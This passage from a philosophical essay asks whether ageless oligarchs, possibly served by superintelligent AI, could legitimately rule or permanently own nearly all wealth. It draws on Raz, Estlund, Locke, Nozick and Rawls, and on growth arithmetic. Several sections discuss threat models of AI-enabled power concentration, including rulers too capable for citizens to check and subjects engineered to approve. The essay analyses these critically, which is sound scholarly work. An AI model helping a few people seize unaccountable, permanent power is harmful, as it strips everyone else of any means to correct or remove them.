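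Thomas Christiano wants institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano points out that we all judge the common good from our own position in society and are easily biased towards our own interests without noticing. If one group makes all the decisions, everybody else has reason to suspect that those decisions favour the group's interests. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see. The kind oligarchs may weigh everyone's interests impartially in private, but nobody else could confirm it. A democracy could not legitimately vote them into permanent power either, because Christiano thinks that an assembly loses its authority when it takes away citizens' equal say.

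Joseph Raz focuses more on what a government does for the people who obey it. Under his normal justification thesis, someone has authority over you if treating their directives as binding is likely to help you follow the reasons that already apply to you better than trying to follow those reasons on your own. The table applies all five tests to the four versions.

| Theory | Basis of the right to rule | Harsh | Kind | Shaped-approval | Rule-bound |
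|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Power to protect subjects | Mostly legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate if it protects them | Legitimate if its enforcers protect them |
| Locke | Free consent, within moral limits | Not legitimate | Not legitimate, as nobody can leave | Not legitimate | Only over those who freely accept it |
| Rawls | A constitution all reasonable citizens can endorse | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Possibly, if it secures equal basic liberties |
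| Christiano | Visibly equal treatment | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Only if everyone keeps an equal say |
| Raz | Helping subjects to do what they have reason to do | Hardly ever legitimate | Legitimate in some matters | Depends on how well the rulers serve them | Legitimate while the rules still serve them |

Of the theorists discussed here, only Hobbes and Raz give the kind oligarchs any right to rule. Hobbes would give that right to almost anyone strong enough to keep the peace, so Raz's theory offers the kind oligarchs a better defence.

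### Rulers who know better

Suppose the oligarchs have managed 40 epidemics and now order a city to stay indoors. A resident already has good reason to avoid infecting her neighbours. She will probably do that better by obeying than by reading about viruses and deciding for herself, so the order binds her. Over a thousand years, the oligarchs could gain the same advantage in banking, irrigation and many other fields.

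On Raz's account, this does not give the rulers authority over everything. They must base each order on reasons that apply to their subjects, so an order that serves only the rulers' own comfort has no authority, however cleverly they have worked it out. Authority also varies from person to person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority about the safety of drugs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out a further restriction, the independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. People partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships, and they would lose this even if someone wiser chose for them.

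Raz gives no formula, but a simple one shows how these conditions fit together. Let *p* be a subject's chance of choosing well by herself and *q* her chance if she obeys the oligarchs. Let *B* be the value of choosing well, and *A* the value of making the choice herself. She should obey if

(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *A*

If she has a 60 percent chance of choosing a good husband, infallible rulers could raise it by at most 40 percentage points. If *A* is greater than 0.4*B*, no amount of wisdom would entitle them to choose for her. For the epidemic, *A* is close to zero and *B* is enormous. The choice of a government is harder to classify. It seems unlike marriage because each voter has very little influence over it, but many people think that a community's control over its own affairs is valuable in itself, in which case *A* would be large.

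Raz's test also has a gap, because it compares obeying an authority only with deciding alone. The oligarchs could therefore pass even if some other government, perhaps a democracy, would serve their subjects much better. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which Schmidt and Barrett describe, a majority is more likely to be right than any individual if certain conditions hold. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 99.9 percent of the time, and few oligarchs could match that. But real voters read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. And if each voter were right only 45 percent of the time, the majority would nearly always be wrong.

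Aristotle had a different reason for preferring rule by many, which was that even the wisest person usually decides better with help from others. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), illustrates this with a school test, on which the best pupil would score even higher by working with the next few. Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting them could only do harm. He thought that person ought to rule, and that it would be ridiculous for anyone else to rule over him. An oligarch with a thousand years' experience might meet this condition, but not if he could still learn anything from his subjects.

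Even if the oligarchs do qualify, Raz's account gives them no right to make their rule permanent. They have authority only as long as they judge better than their subjects. They might do so for a million years and have authority throughout, but this would not entitle them to prevent their subjects from ever removing them. To justify that, they would have to show today that people will always do better by obeying them, even in circumstances that nobody can yet imagine.

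### How would the subjects find out?

The subjects need some way to tell that their rulers know better. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's orders are no help if identifying the expert and working out what she wants is as hard as solving the original problem. He thinks citizens who disagree deeply would have reason to follow different experts or none, so no expert would have general authority over all of them. An oligarchy's subjects can easily find out who is in charge and what the rulers want, but that doesn't help them judge whether the rulers deserve their power.

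Kirby quotes Raz's later view that "to exist authorities must be knowable". On this reading, a subject must reliably believe that her rulers meet the conditions for legitimate authority, and a reasonable inquiry would have to confirm her belief. Kirby also finds passages where Raz seems not to require such a belief, and thinks Raz has to choose. If subjects must be able to recognise a legitimate authority, they can obey it and still rely on their own judgement, as they do when they choose to follow good advice. If they need not, rulers might have authority over people who sincerely and sensibly doubt them, an outcome the kind oligarchs would much prefer.

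Rost considers how subjects might check a ruler far more capable than they are. He is writing about a superintelligent machine with a limited role in government, but his argument can apply to any rulers with the same advantage. Citizens can judge a central banker by looking at inflation, without following the banker's reasoning. Legislators, helped by a few economists, can question the bank and replace its head. Rost calls this difference in ability "bounded".

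When the difference is "radical", these checks all fail. The ruler's decisions change so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. He can predict which statistics people will judge him by and make those look good. He may even be the only one able to say whether the statistics measure anything worth having. The oligarchs' subjects also have no other country left to compare theirs with, whereas Soviet party members could at least see that people elsewhere were richer.

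Rost distinguishes reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that humans could not follow even if they saw all of it. A judge's 200-page opinion is tiring to read, but a diligent reader can understand it. Oligarchs with ordinary brains and very long memories could likewise publish their reasons, and an intelligent subject could spend a few years checking them. Oligarchs who had enhanced their minds beyond human understanding might rule far better, but their subjects would find it much harder to tell whether they did. Raz's test is therefore easiest to apply to rulers who offer only a modest improvement.

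Rost acknowledges that his standards come from democratic and republican theory, so it may not be surprising that a superhuman ruler fails them. He replies that existing institutions have a mixed record by the same standards. Someone who cares only about results also faces the subjects' difficulty, because she too needs a way to find out what the results are.

### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund would object even if everyone could see that the oligarchs knew best. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a post on the debate site Cato Unbound, he imagines somebody who is right about what the law should be and therefore concludes that he should rule. "You might be correct," Estlund replies, "but what makes you boss?" In *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), he grants that his morally wise mother might govern better than a panel of economists, but he doesn't think this would entitle her to rule.

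The missing step would be a principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Estlund tests this principle on the Catholic Church. If the principle were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. The oligarchs are certainly powerful enough to decide by themselves whether they know best.

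Estlund proposes instead that superior knowledge justifies power only if people with a wide range of views could accept the claim to that knowledge. Their views may be mistaken, but not crazy or vicious. In his 2003 essay, he sets aside anyone who objects to an arrangement because it does not make him king or gives too much power to the fairies. But he thinks doubts about whether the pope has special moral knowledge should count, even if the pope does have it.

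Estlund also shows how such a doubt might arise even about people who are well qualified. Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people to govern wisely, but argues that educated people may also share some bias of race or class that cancels the benefit, and that there may be other biases nobody has yet learned to look for. The oligarchs have never grown old, and they have not had to obey anybody for centuries. A subject could reasonably suspect that this has left gaps in their moral understanding, without being able to identify them.

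Bryan Caplan, who was defending economists in the same debate, answered in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people too. If it is arrogant to boss people because you know better, he asked, how much more arrogant is it when you don't? Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities are bosses, but said his own question was not rhetorical, since some bosses are legitimate. By his standard, equal voting has the advantage that nobody has to accept that somebody else is wiser.

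The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Some reasonable people doubt, for example, that the majority should rule. If Mulligan is right, Estlund needs a narrower account of which objections count. The oligarchs would still have more to prove, because their subjects, unlike citizens of a democracy, could not change the government or its policies later if they had been wrong to trust it.

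*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by Caplan, describes Jason Brennan's view that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy by claiming only that incompetent people are not entitled to exercise power over others, not that experts are entitled to it. This gives the oligarchs limited support, because a subject can be competent without being nearly as wise as they are. To exclude every competent subject, Brennan would have to raise the standard of competence until only the oligarchs could meet it.

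The oligarchs could still satisfy the letter of Estlund's requirement. They would need subjects who all accepted their claim to know best, and with good enough technology they could create such subjects.

### Approval that the rulers produced

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks a dictator with advanced technology would more probably rule people designed to endorse him than the kind of population people often imagine, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where many secretly hate the regime. Most of his subjects might be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, but parents or governments might eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too. The dictator would not need to watch or threaten anybody, because he would know they would never rebel.

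The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean that people believe in their rulers' authority. By that definition, no regime could be more legitimate than this one. David Beetham objected that power is legitimate only if one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they call it legitimate. But these rulers have chosen those beliefs as well as people's belief in their authority, so their regime would also meet Beetham's definition.

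Bernard Williams thought that every state must offer its subjects a justification of its power, and that keeping order is not enough. Under what he calls the critical theory principle, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power in question produced it. This principle applies even to oligarchs who design people's values before those people exist. The design itself may coerce nobody, but the oligarchs can fix everyone's values only because they would forcibly stop anybody who tried to bring children up differently.

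In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggests asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A subject might discover that engineers designed her, before she was born, to admire the oligarchs. If she finds no other reason to admire them, her approval did nothing to justify their rule, but some of it may survive if she can point to the hospitals and the honest courts.

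Jon Elster discusses a related problem, adaptive preferences, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's opinion is no evidence of whether he is better off without them, since he holds it only because he failed to get them. Many subjects of an ordinary dictatorship are like the fox. They once wanted a say in government and stopped wanting it when it became hopeless. A designed subject never wanted a say, so Elster's account does not explain what is wrong with her approval.

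Serene Khader pays more attention to how people live than to what they used to want. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she studies people in poverty who seem to accept their deprivation. She regards a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if bad conditions helped to form it, and if the person would probably change it after reflection and under better conditions. Designed subjects of the harsh oligarchs meet the first two conditions, but they might not meet the third, because a thorough designer would make sure that they never changed their minds. Under the kind oligarchs, whether subjects meet even the first condition depends on whether someone can flourish without any political power, which the two sides dispute.

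Subjects could also change their own preferences. MacAskill thinks that an extremist might prove his loyalty by giving himself a permanent preference for his party. Elster distinguishes the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately shaping one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended, and objects much less to the second. But suppose a subject makes herself love the oligarchs because she expects to live under them for ever and would rather enjoy it. Her choice is sensible, but her consent is only about as free as that of Hume's passenger.

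### Is this any different from bringing up a child?

The difficulty is that everybody gets their first values from somebody else, so if approval that others have shaped never counts, no government has approval that counts. Locke himself thought that early peoples chose to live under kings partly because they had been used to a father's rule since infancy. Democracies teach schoolchildren to value democracy and depend on the approval this produces.

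One possible way to draw the line is by whose interests the shaping serves. Parents teach a child to tell the truth largely for her benefit, but if they teach her that she must never leave home, they do it for their own. This test sorts many cases correctly, but not all. Democratic governments gain from civic education, and kind oligarchs might make their subjects contented purely for the subjects' sake.

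Williams's question about disclosure is useful for judging civic education. A citizen who learns that her school trained her to like elections can still see what elections are for and look up how countries without them have fared. But a designer could prepare for disclosure by making a subject who learns everything about her origins and doesn't mind. We would then have to ask what she would think without that indifference, and it is unclear who "she" would be, since no earlier version of her minded.

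It may be better to ask whether she would still have approved if the oligarchs had ruled badly. People brought up to love their country's government do turn against it when it starves them or sends their sons to a pointless war, so their approval is some evidence that it rules well. If a designed subject would approve of kind and cruel rulers alike, her approval is no evidence of which kind she has. An outsider who thought the rulers equally likely to be kind or cruel should still think so after learning that all their designed subjects adore them. Raz seems to require that subjects know their rulers are legitimate, but these subjects can't be said to know it, because they would be just as sure if it were false.

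This test is the same whether a parent, a school or an engineer did the shaping. It also comes in degrees, so a strict religious upbringing may make a person's approval of her church count for less without making it worthless. Under this test, it might be acceptable for the oligarchs to make people who were calm, sociable and inclined to trust others, provided that those people would notice bad government and resent it.

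Raz's theory has another weakness here. He thinks most reasons don't depend on what anyone believes, so the oligarchs could not make cruelty good for people by teaching them to enjoy it. But he also thinks people give themselves new reasons when they take up projects and commitments. Rulers who chose their subjects' projects would therefore be choosing some of the reasons they then claimed to help their subjects act on. For example, they could create people whose deepest ambition was to maintain the palace gardens, then take credit for helping them achieve it.

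### Consent on behalf of the unborn

The oligarchs might have gained power more respectably, through a vote. Suppose that after a terrible war, every adult in the world votes to give ten trusted people permanent power. Nobody has manipulated the voters, and they all understand that neither they nor their descendants can ever reverse the decision.

Locke would say that people who agreed to permanent rule could bind only themselves. Someone who expressly joins a state remains its subject for good, unless the state dissolves or it expels him. Even so, no agreement could give the ten rulers absolute power. And a father "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because a child is born a subject of no government and is free to choose one when he grows up. Parents may decide for their children only until the children are old enough to decide for themselves.

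Locke does leave one way round this. A father can attach conditions to his land, so a son who wants to inherit it must join the state it belongs to. This seems fairly harmless when the son can refuse the estate and settle somewhere else. In the oligarchs' world, all the land comes with the same condition, so descendants can't escape it by settling elsewhere. The voters could therefore bind their descendants in practice without formally consenting for them.

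Hume thought that Locke's account ignored how generations follow one another. If they replaced each other all at once, as silkworms do, each could choose its own constitution. Because people are born and die every hour, newcomers must mostly accept the arrangements they find, or there would be no stability. The oligarchs could make the same argument to anyone born into their world. But the overlap Hume described also lets arrangements change gradually, as new people gain influence and old ones lose it. If the ten rulers never leave, newcomers accept their elders' arrangements without ever getting the chance to change them.

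The unborn would also greatly outnumber the voters. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate that, if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 people can be expected to live in the future for every person alive today. On that estimate, a unanimous vote would express the consent of roughly one in 10,000 of the people it bound.

Perhaps actual consent is too much to ask, since no state can get it from people who do not yet exist. Immanuel Kant treated the social contract as a test of whether everybody could have consented to a law. Most people can imagine consenting to a great deal after a terrible war, so his test might justify emergency rule by the ten. It is much harder to believe that everyone born over the next million years could have consented to that rule continuing whether or not the emergency had ended.

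Estlund goes further in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that refusing consent is sometimes wrong and that a wrongful refusal has no effect. His example is a flight attendant who directs the passengers after a plane crash. If a passenger ought to agree to follow her instructions, he cannot escape her authority by refusing. A survivor of the war might likewise be wrong to reject the ten. But the flight attendant's authority ends when everyone is safe, and a passenger's grandchildren would do no wrong by refusing to follow her instructions.

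One could object that we already govern later people without asking them, through debts, borders and laws that outlast us. Schmidt and Barrett report Ludvig Beckman's reply that present governments do not really rule future people, because future people can repeal or modify any law we pass. Even if this reply works for ordinary governments, the oligarchs cannot use it, because they would still be ruling in the distant future and people then could repeal nothing without their permission.

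The remaining possibility is to ask each generation in turn, by letting the adults vote every 30 years on whether to keep the ten rulers, who would sincerely promise to leave if they lost. This might make their rule legitimate even by Locke's standard, if they also accepted limits on their power and let anyone who voted against them live independently. But they could no longer count on ruling for ever. Even with a 99 percent chance of winning each vote, they would have only about a 37 percent chance of winning 100 in a row, over 3,000 years. To be sure of winning every vote, they would have to produce voters who could not turn against them, and those voters' consent would not count.

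## Can a few people come to own everything fairly and keep it for good?

Ten oligarchs could come to own almost everything over a few centuries without seizing any of it. They could found successful companies, invest the profits and buy land from willing sellers, and everyone they dealt with would have agreed to the deal. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), judged property by how people came to own it, so his theory is the owners' best chance of showing that they have wronged nobody.

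### A history of fair deals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* sets out Nozick's entitlement theory. You are entitled to something if you acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or if it reached you through fair transfers, such as gifts and sales, from somebody who acquired it that way. Anyone who breaks these rules owes redress. If everybody is entitled to what they have, the distribution is just, however unequal it may be.

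Nozick thought nobody could judge a distribution from the figures alone. Suppose Ann has an income of 4, Ben 22 and Carl 13. We need to know how they came to have these incomes, because Ann might be Ben's slave and Carl her overseer.

Nozick's most famous argument starts from whatever distribution of wealth you consider fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. If the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, it is hard to see what was unjust. And if the state takes the money back, the fans were never free to use what was supposedly theirs. The argument applies to any amount. If people keep buying what ten sellers offer, and the ten keep investing the proceeds, they could eventually own most of the world without cheating anyone.

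Rawls replied that in a just society, people earn their money knowing that the state will tax some of it, so Chamberlain is entitled only to what the published rules leave him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that the rules would have to keep changing as the economy changed, and each change would upset somebody's reasonable expectations. This objection has some force for someone planning for retirement, but an owner who plans to keep his fortune for a thousand years can hardly expect the tax code to stay the same.

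Few actual fortunes would pass Nozick's test, because the history of almost everything people own includes some theft, fraud or conquest. He suggested that groups who had probably gained from past injustice might have to make rough payments to groups who had probably lost. The encyclopedia presumes that only current victims would have a claim, and only against current beneficiaries. An ageless thief would remain a beneficiary for as long as he kept the money, but after his victims died, nobody would have a claim against him unless their descendants also counted as victims.

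### Leaving others no worse off

Nozick took one limit on ownership from Locke, who said that anyone taking land from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In Nozick's weaker version, the Lockean proviso, taking something does not create a permanent right to it if people who can no longer use it end up worse off. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. Nor may the owner of one water hole charge whatever he likes if all the others dry up. The owner of the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor to leave.

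A buyer cannot avoid the proviso by acquiring all the water a little at a time. Nozick thought such a monopoly would almost never arise, because the price of the remaining water would rise as the buyer bought more. He had to imagine someone secretly bidding for every owner's water at once, with each owner selling because he believed he could easily buy more from the others.

Ten people could own everything without violating the proviso if they compensated anyone left worse off. The proviso also ignores the loss of the chance to become an owner, so people born after the ten have bought up the world have no complaint under it merely because nothing is left to acquire. Mises Wire, a libertarian website, quotes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's objection that one person could take all the land if she hired everybody else and paid them enough to leave them no worse off. Otsuka's teacher G. A. Cohen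 had made the same objection. Cohen argues in *Nozick on Appropriation* that even if people fully own themselves, it does not follow that some may own vastly more of the world than others.

How much the ten would have to pay depends on what "worse off" is measured against. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Nozick never carefully specified this baseline, but he probably meant something like how well a person would have lived if natural resources had stayed in common. If someone could have gathered and grown the equivalent of $1,000 a year on common land, the owners would need to leave her at least that well off. In a modern economy, most people who can find work easily meet that standard.

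If machines did all the work, however, Otsuka's landowner would have no reason to hire anyone. A person with no wages, no property and no common land to farm would be worse off than a gatherer, so the owners would have to support her. Nozick expected the proviso to matter only in catastrophes or on desert islands, but here it would protect everyone who had lived by working. It would guarantee them only about a gatherer's standard of living, though the ten could easily afford a hundred times as much.

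The encyclopedia mentions another possible comparison, with how well a person would live if all property were now returned to the common. This is also a low standard in an ordinary economy, where people may neglect farms and factories that belong to nobody. But machines that ran and repaired themselves might produce just as much whoever owned them. Each person's baseline could then be close to an equal share of the output, and the ten would have to give nearly all of it away. Nozick left open which comparison to use, so the proviso could require them to give away very little or almost everything.

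Even very generous payments would compensate people only for lost welfare. Suppose a woman used to farm common land as she pleased, and now receives ten times as much on condition that she follows her landlord's rules about visitors, religion and bedtime. If she is better off overall, she has no complaint under the proviso. The proviso would prevent the landlords from driving her off the Earth, as it prevents the island's owner from expelling the sailor, but wherever she lived, she would have to accept their terms.

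Nozick thought that some property rights should weaken with time. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because nobody would have had it without him. By that reasoning, the inventor of a treatment for ageing could sell it only to Krugman's evergarchs. But someone else would probably have invented it eventually, so Nozick suggested that patents should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. He also suggested that the law might limit a finder's right to bequeath a rare natural substance. A limit on bequests would not affect an owner who never died, but a time limit on patents would still work, although the patent holder could keep whatever he had earned before it ran out.

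### When wealth shares stop moving

Nozick's theory may permit ten people to keep nearly everything, but they could still lose it. Large fortunes have tended to shrink as their owners made mistakes, divided their money among heirs or lost customers to newcomers. Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, argued in the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* that AI could end much of this.

Scott Alexander summarises the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Once AI does all the work, including founding and running companies, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone can get about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone earns the same rate of return. The economy may grow enormously, but each person's share of it stays about what it was when labour lost its value. Inequality may rise sharply just before then, if shares in AI companies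 gain far more than everything else.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a group starts with a share *s*₀ of all wealth, its wealth grows at a continuously compounded rate *a*, and everybody else's grows at a rate *b*. After *t* years its share *s* satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *s*₀ / (1 − *s*₀) × e^((*a* − *b*)*t*)

Only the difference between the two rates matters, whether the economy as a whole grows by 2 percent a year or 200. The table shows what happens to ten people who start with 60 percent.

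| Years | Same growth as everyone else | One percentage point faster | One percentage point slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| 200 | 60% | 92% | 17% |
| 300 | 60% | 97% | 7% |
| 400 | 60% | 98.8% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 60% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

With a one-point advantage, the ten own more than 99 percent of wealth after about 419 years. They could gain that advantage by spending a smaller share of their wealth than others do. If everyone earns 5 percent, but the ten spend 1 percent of their wealth each year and everybody else spends 2 percent, the ten's wealth grows a point faster. Spending so little would be easy for someone with $1 billion, who would still have $10 million a year to live on. Equal returns are therefore not enough to keep wealth shares fixed, and the frozen share in the table may be too optimistic.

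The rest of humanity could still become much richer. If the ten people's wealth grew at 3 percent and everyone else's at 2 percent, everyone else would have about 22,000 times as much wealth after 500 years, though their share of the total would have fallen from 40 percent to less than half a percent. Someone who cares only about how well people live would have little to object to, and Nozick's proviso would probably be satisfied by a wide margin.

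Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks the prediction could fail in several ways. One is that rich people have children. If each of the ten had four children, and their descendants did the same, each great-great-great-grandchild would inherit about a thousandth of the original fortune. But the fortunes would be divided this way only if owners died or gave their money away while alive. Alexander suggests some plutocrats might use artificial wombs and robot nannies to raise thousands of heirs, but doubts this would solve the problem, since other plutocrats would not do the same.

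A basic income from the state would let people without capital start saving. Alexander imagines that early on, investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Somebody who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would then have $25 million, while a friend who spent it all would have nothing saved. This would let some poor people catch up with people who were once richer, but it would also give an enormous advantage to whoever started saving first. A thousand years later, eight billion ageless people from our own time might be far richer than the 92 billion born after them, and the oligarchy would then be an entire generation.

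Alexander considers taxation a likelier solution. Voters who accept billionaires for the sake of economic growth may be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". If the ten had a one-point advantage, a 2 percent annual wealth tax would turn it into a one-point disadvantage and reduce their share to about 1 percent after 500 years, even if the state spent the money without making anybody else richer. Another approach is to limit fortunes before they form. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. Both methods work only if somebody has the power to impose them on the rich and keep them in place.

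### Would trade break up the fortunes?

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that early concentrations of wealth would last. They compare the fear of permanent oligarchy to Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis as capital piled up in a few hands. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

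Goldstein and Salib give three reasons to expect the same again. Owners trade resources, which tend to reach whoever can make the most valuable use of them. An owner who hoards a resource encourages other people to invent a substitute, and owning the resource does not give him a monopoly on new ideas about how to use it. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib would even let whoever first reaches resources in space keep medium-sized pieces of them, because they expect trade to allocate those resources better than collective ownership would.

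MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse had worried that trade might stop. If two owners each want as many galaxies as possible, value every extra galaxy equally and do not mind waiting, any galaxy one gains is a galaxy the other loses. They would have no reason to swap, so the first division of the universe would be permanent. Goldstein and Salib reply that the two could still specialise. If one is better at designing spacecraft and the other at building computers, together they can reach galaxies that the expansion of space would otherwise have put beyond both.

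This is a good answer to the claim that there would be nothing to trade, but trade would not necessarily make fortunes more equal. Someone who sells a mine at a fair price is as rich afterwards as before. Two galactic owners can trade profitably for ever and keep the same shares of wealth, while people who own nothing have nothing to offer them. Trade could put every farm and factory to its best use while ten people kept the proceeds.

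Substitutes are more dangerous to the rich because they can make a fortune worthless, but only if an outsider invents them. If AI systems do the inventing, their owners will usually own the new product as well as the old one. The threat therefore depends largely on whether the owners of the other 40 percent of wealth have good AI. Breaking up companies also does less to reduce fortunes than it seems to. When the Supreme Court split Standard Oil in 1911, Rockefeller received shares in the companies that replaced it and became richer.

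*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which a few AI companies control much of the world's intellectual labour. Since the 1970s, regulators have mostly asked whether a merger will harm consumers, for example by raising prices. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, suggests that competition policy could do more by returning to its older aim of preventing private power from threatening democracy. John Sherman, the senator behind America's first federal antitrust law, argued in 1890 that people who would not accept an emperor "should not submit to an autocrat of trade".

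That aim would require new measurements. Regulators commonly measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. An industry of ten equal companies scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which American regulators would not call highly concentrated. But if the same ten people each owned one company in every industry, they would own the entire economy, yet every industry would still score 0.1. Carvalho proposes tracing how much of the economy particular people control across all their companies.

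The owners can control companies worth far more than their own wealth. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor can control companies worth $300 billion in total, though he is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits. The ten owners would need 419 years to own 99 percent of the world's wealth, but they could control 99 percent of its companies sooner if that took much less wealth.

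Carvalho expects the main obstacle to be resistance from the AI companies, which can spend heavily on lobbying and lawyers. Citizens may then have to hope that factions of the elite will quarrel, or that one will side with the public. Antitrust law can restrain the ten only as long as they don't control its enforcers.

### Wealth that buys power

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the legal scholar Julie Cohen defines oligarchy as the use of extreme wealth to gain and protect lasting advantages for oneself. She argues that the libertarian ideal of a minimal state largely overlooks private power, which can grow out of the voluntary cooperation Nozick wanted to encourage and then take over public institutions. In her view, today's technology billionaires depend on a strong, wealthy state to enrich them, so they want to rearrange it to suit themselves rather than weaken it.

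Nozick's minimal state would be unusually easy to take over. It grows out of a private company that sells protection and becomes dominant in its area. Nozick thought other businesses would not become monopolies this way, because they do not use force against their rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting state as having shareholders, executives and clients, but no legislature or elections. Ten people who owned everything else could buy the shares and gain control of the courts and the police without a coup or election fraud.

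Rawls thought a just society had to prevent money from turning into political power. He accepted that rich people would get more use than poor people out of most freedoms, but he held that political liberties such as voting and running for office must have their "fair value". This means that citizens who are equally able and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their wealth or class. Political influence needs this special protection because people compete for it, so a rich person's national advertising campaign can easily drown out a poorer neighbour's leaflet.

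The 300 billionaires who supplied 19 percent of contributions in the 2024 American election would already be a problem by this standard. Rawls supported public funding of elections and limits on donations, but he did not think they were enough. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he rejected even a capitalist welfare state that provides a decent minimum, because it lets a small class own nearly all the means of production and thereby control much of political life. He preferred arrangements that spread capital widely from the start. The ten owners would therefore fail Rawls's test even if they paid everyone a generous income.

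Separating wealth from politics may not be enough to satisfy somebody who objects to great wealth only because it buys power. Suppose the ten may not donate to parties, own newspapers, hire lobbyists or promise jobs to ministers. Each has one vote, and the police enforce these rules perfectly. The ten still own every house, farm, power station and data centre. Carvalho warns that AI companies could stage something like a national strike by refusing to serve a country that displeased them. An owner who closes his factories after an unwelcome vote is declining to use his property, not bribing anybody, but a legislature that expects him to do so will hesitate to tax him.

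To remove this threat, the government would need the power to keep the factories open, force their sale or tax the owners heavily. Goldstein and Salib think a democracy would have that power. If one private company owned all the AI, most voters would gain from seizing its wealth and sharing it out, so politicians who wanted to win elections would have every reason to do it. The redistributed money could also help ordinary people buy their own AI systems. But then the ten would own everything only for as long as the voters let them, so they would be extremely rich but not permanent rulers.

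A constitution could protect them by forbidding such interference with property. Nozick would have some sympathy with this, since he thought taxing people to achieve a fairer distribution made others part-owners of the people taxed. Elections could then continue, but the winners would have no say over what the factories made, who lived where or what the machines did. The ten would decide all of this as owners, without needing to influence the government. Separating wealth from political power can therefore answer the complaint only if voters can take the wealth away. Voters would have to keep that ability in every generation, and owners who never died could wait for a legislature willing to give it up.

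## Would secure rulers become better or worse, and could their rule be the lesser evil?

Owners who outlasted every hostile legislature would answer to nobody, so everyone else's lives would depend on what sort of people those owners were or became. Lord Acton made the usual prediction in 1887, when he wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. But every ruler Acton could have studied was in some danger of losing power, which immortal oligarchs would hardly need to fear.

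In 2026, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it published a debate on whether this difference matters if a superintelligent AI obeys one person or a few people. Each wrote a statement, sent it privately to the other and then revised it to respond to the other's arguments. After about ten rounds in a month, they agreed to stop and publish, though they still disagreed.

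### Why security might improve people

Herd thinks that competing for power corrupts people, but holding it securely does not. A king who lost his throne might be tortured to death along with his family, so he had good reason to strike first. He also needed his subjects' labour, and his courtiers told him what he wanted to hear. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would face none of these pressures. Herd also claims that most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm, and that people's characters change with their circumstances more than we tend to think. A ruler this secure should therefore behave better than earlier rulers, and should improve over the centuries.

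Such a ruler could also be generous while giving up almost nothing. Russian nobles could not free their serfs without becoming poorer, and Herd believes that they treated serfs worst when they faced ruin. He admits that he learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models, so this is weak support. A better-documented example is the Soviet region of Ryazan, whose party chief promised Khrushchev in 1959 to triple its meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed, and he killed himself the following year. An honest superintelligence would have told Khrushchev that the plan could not work.

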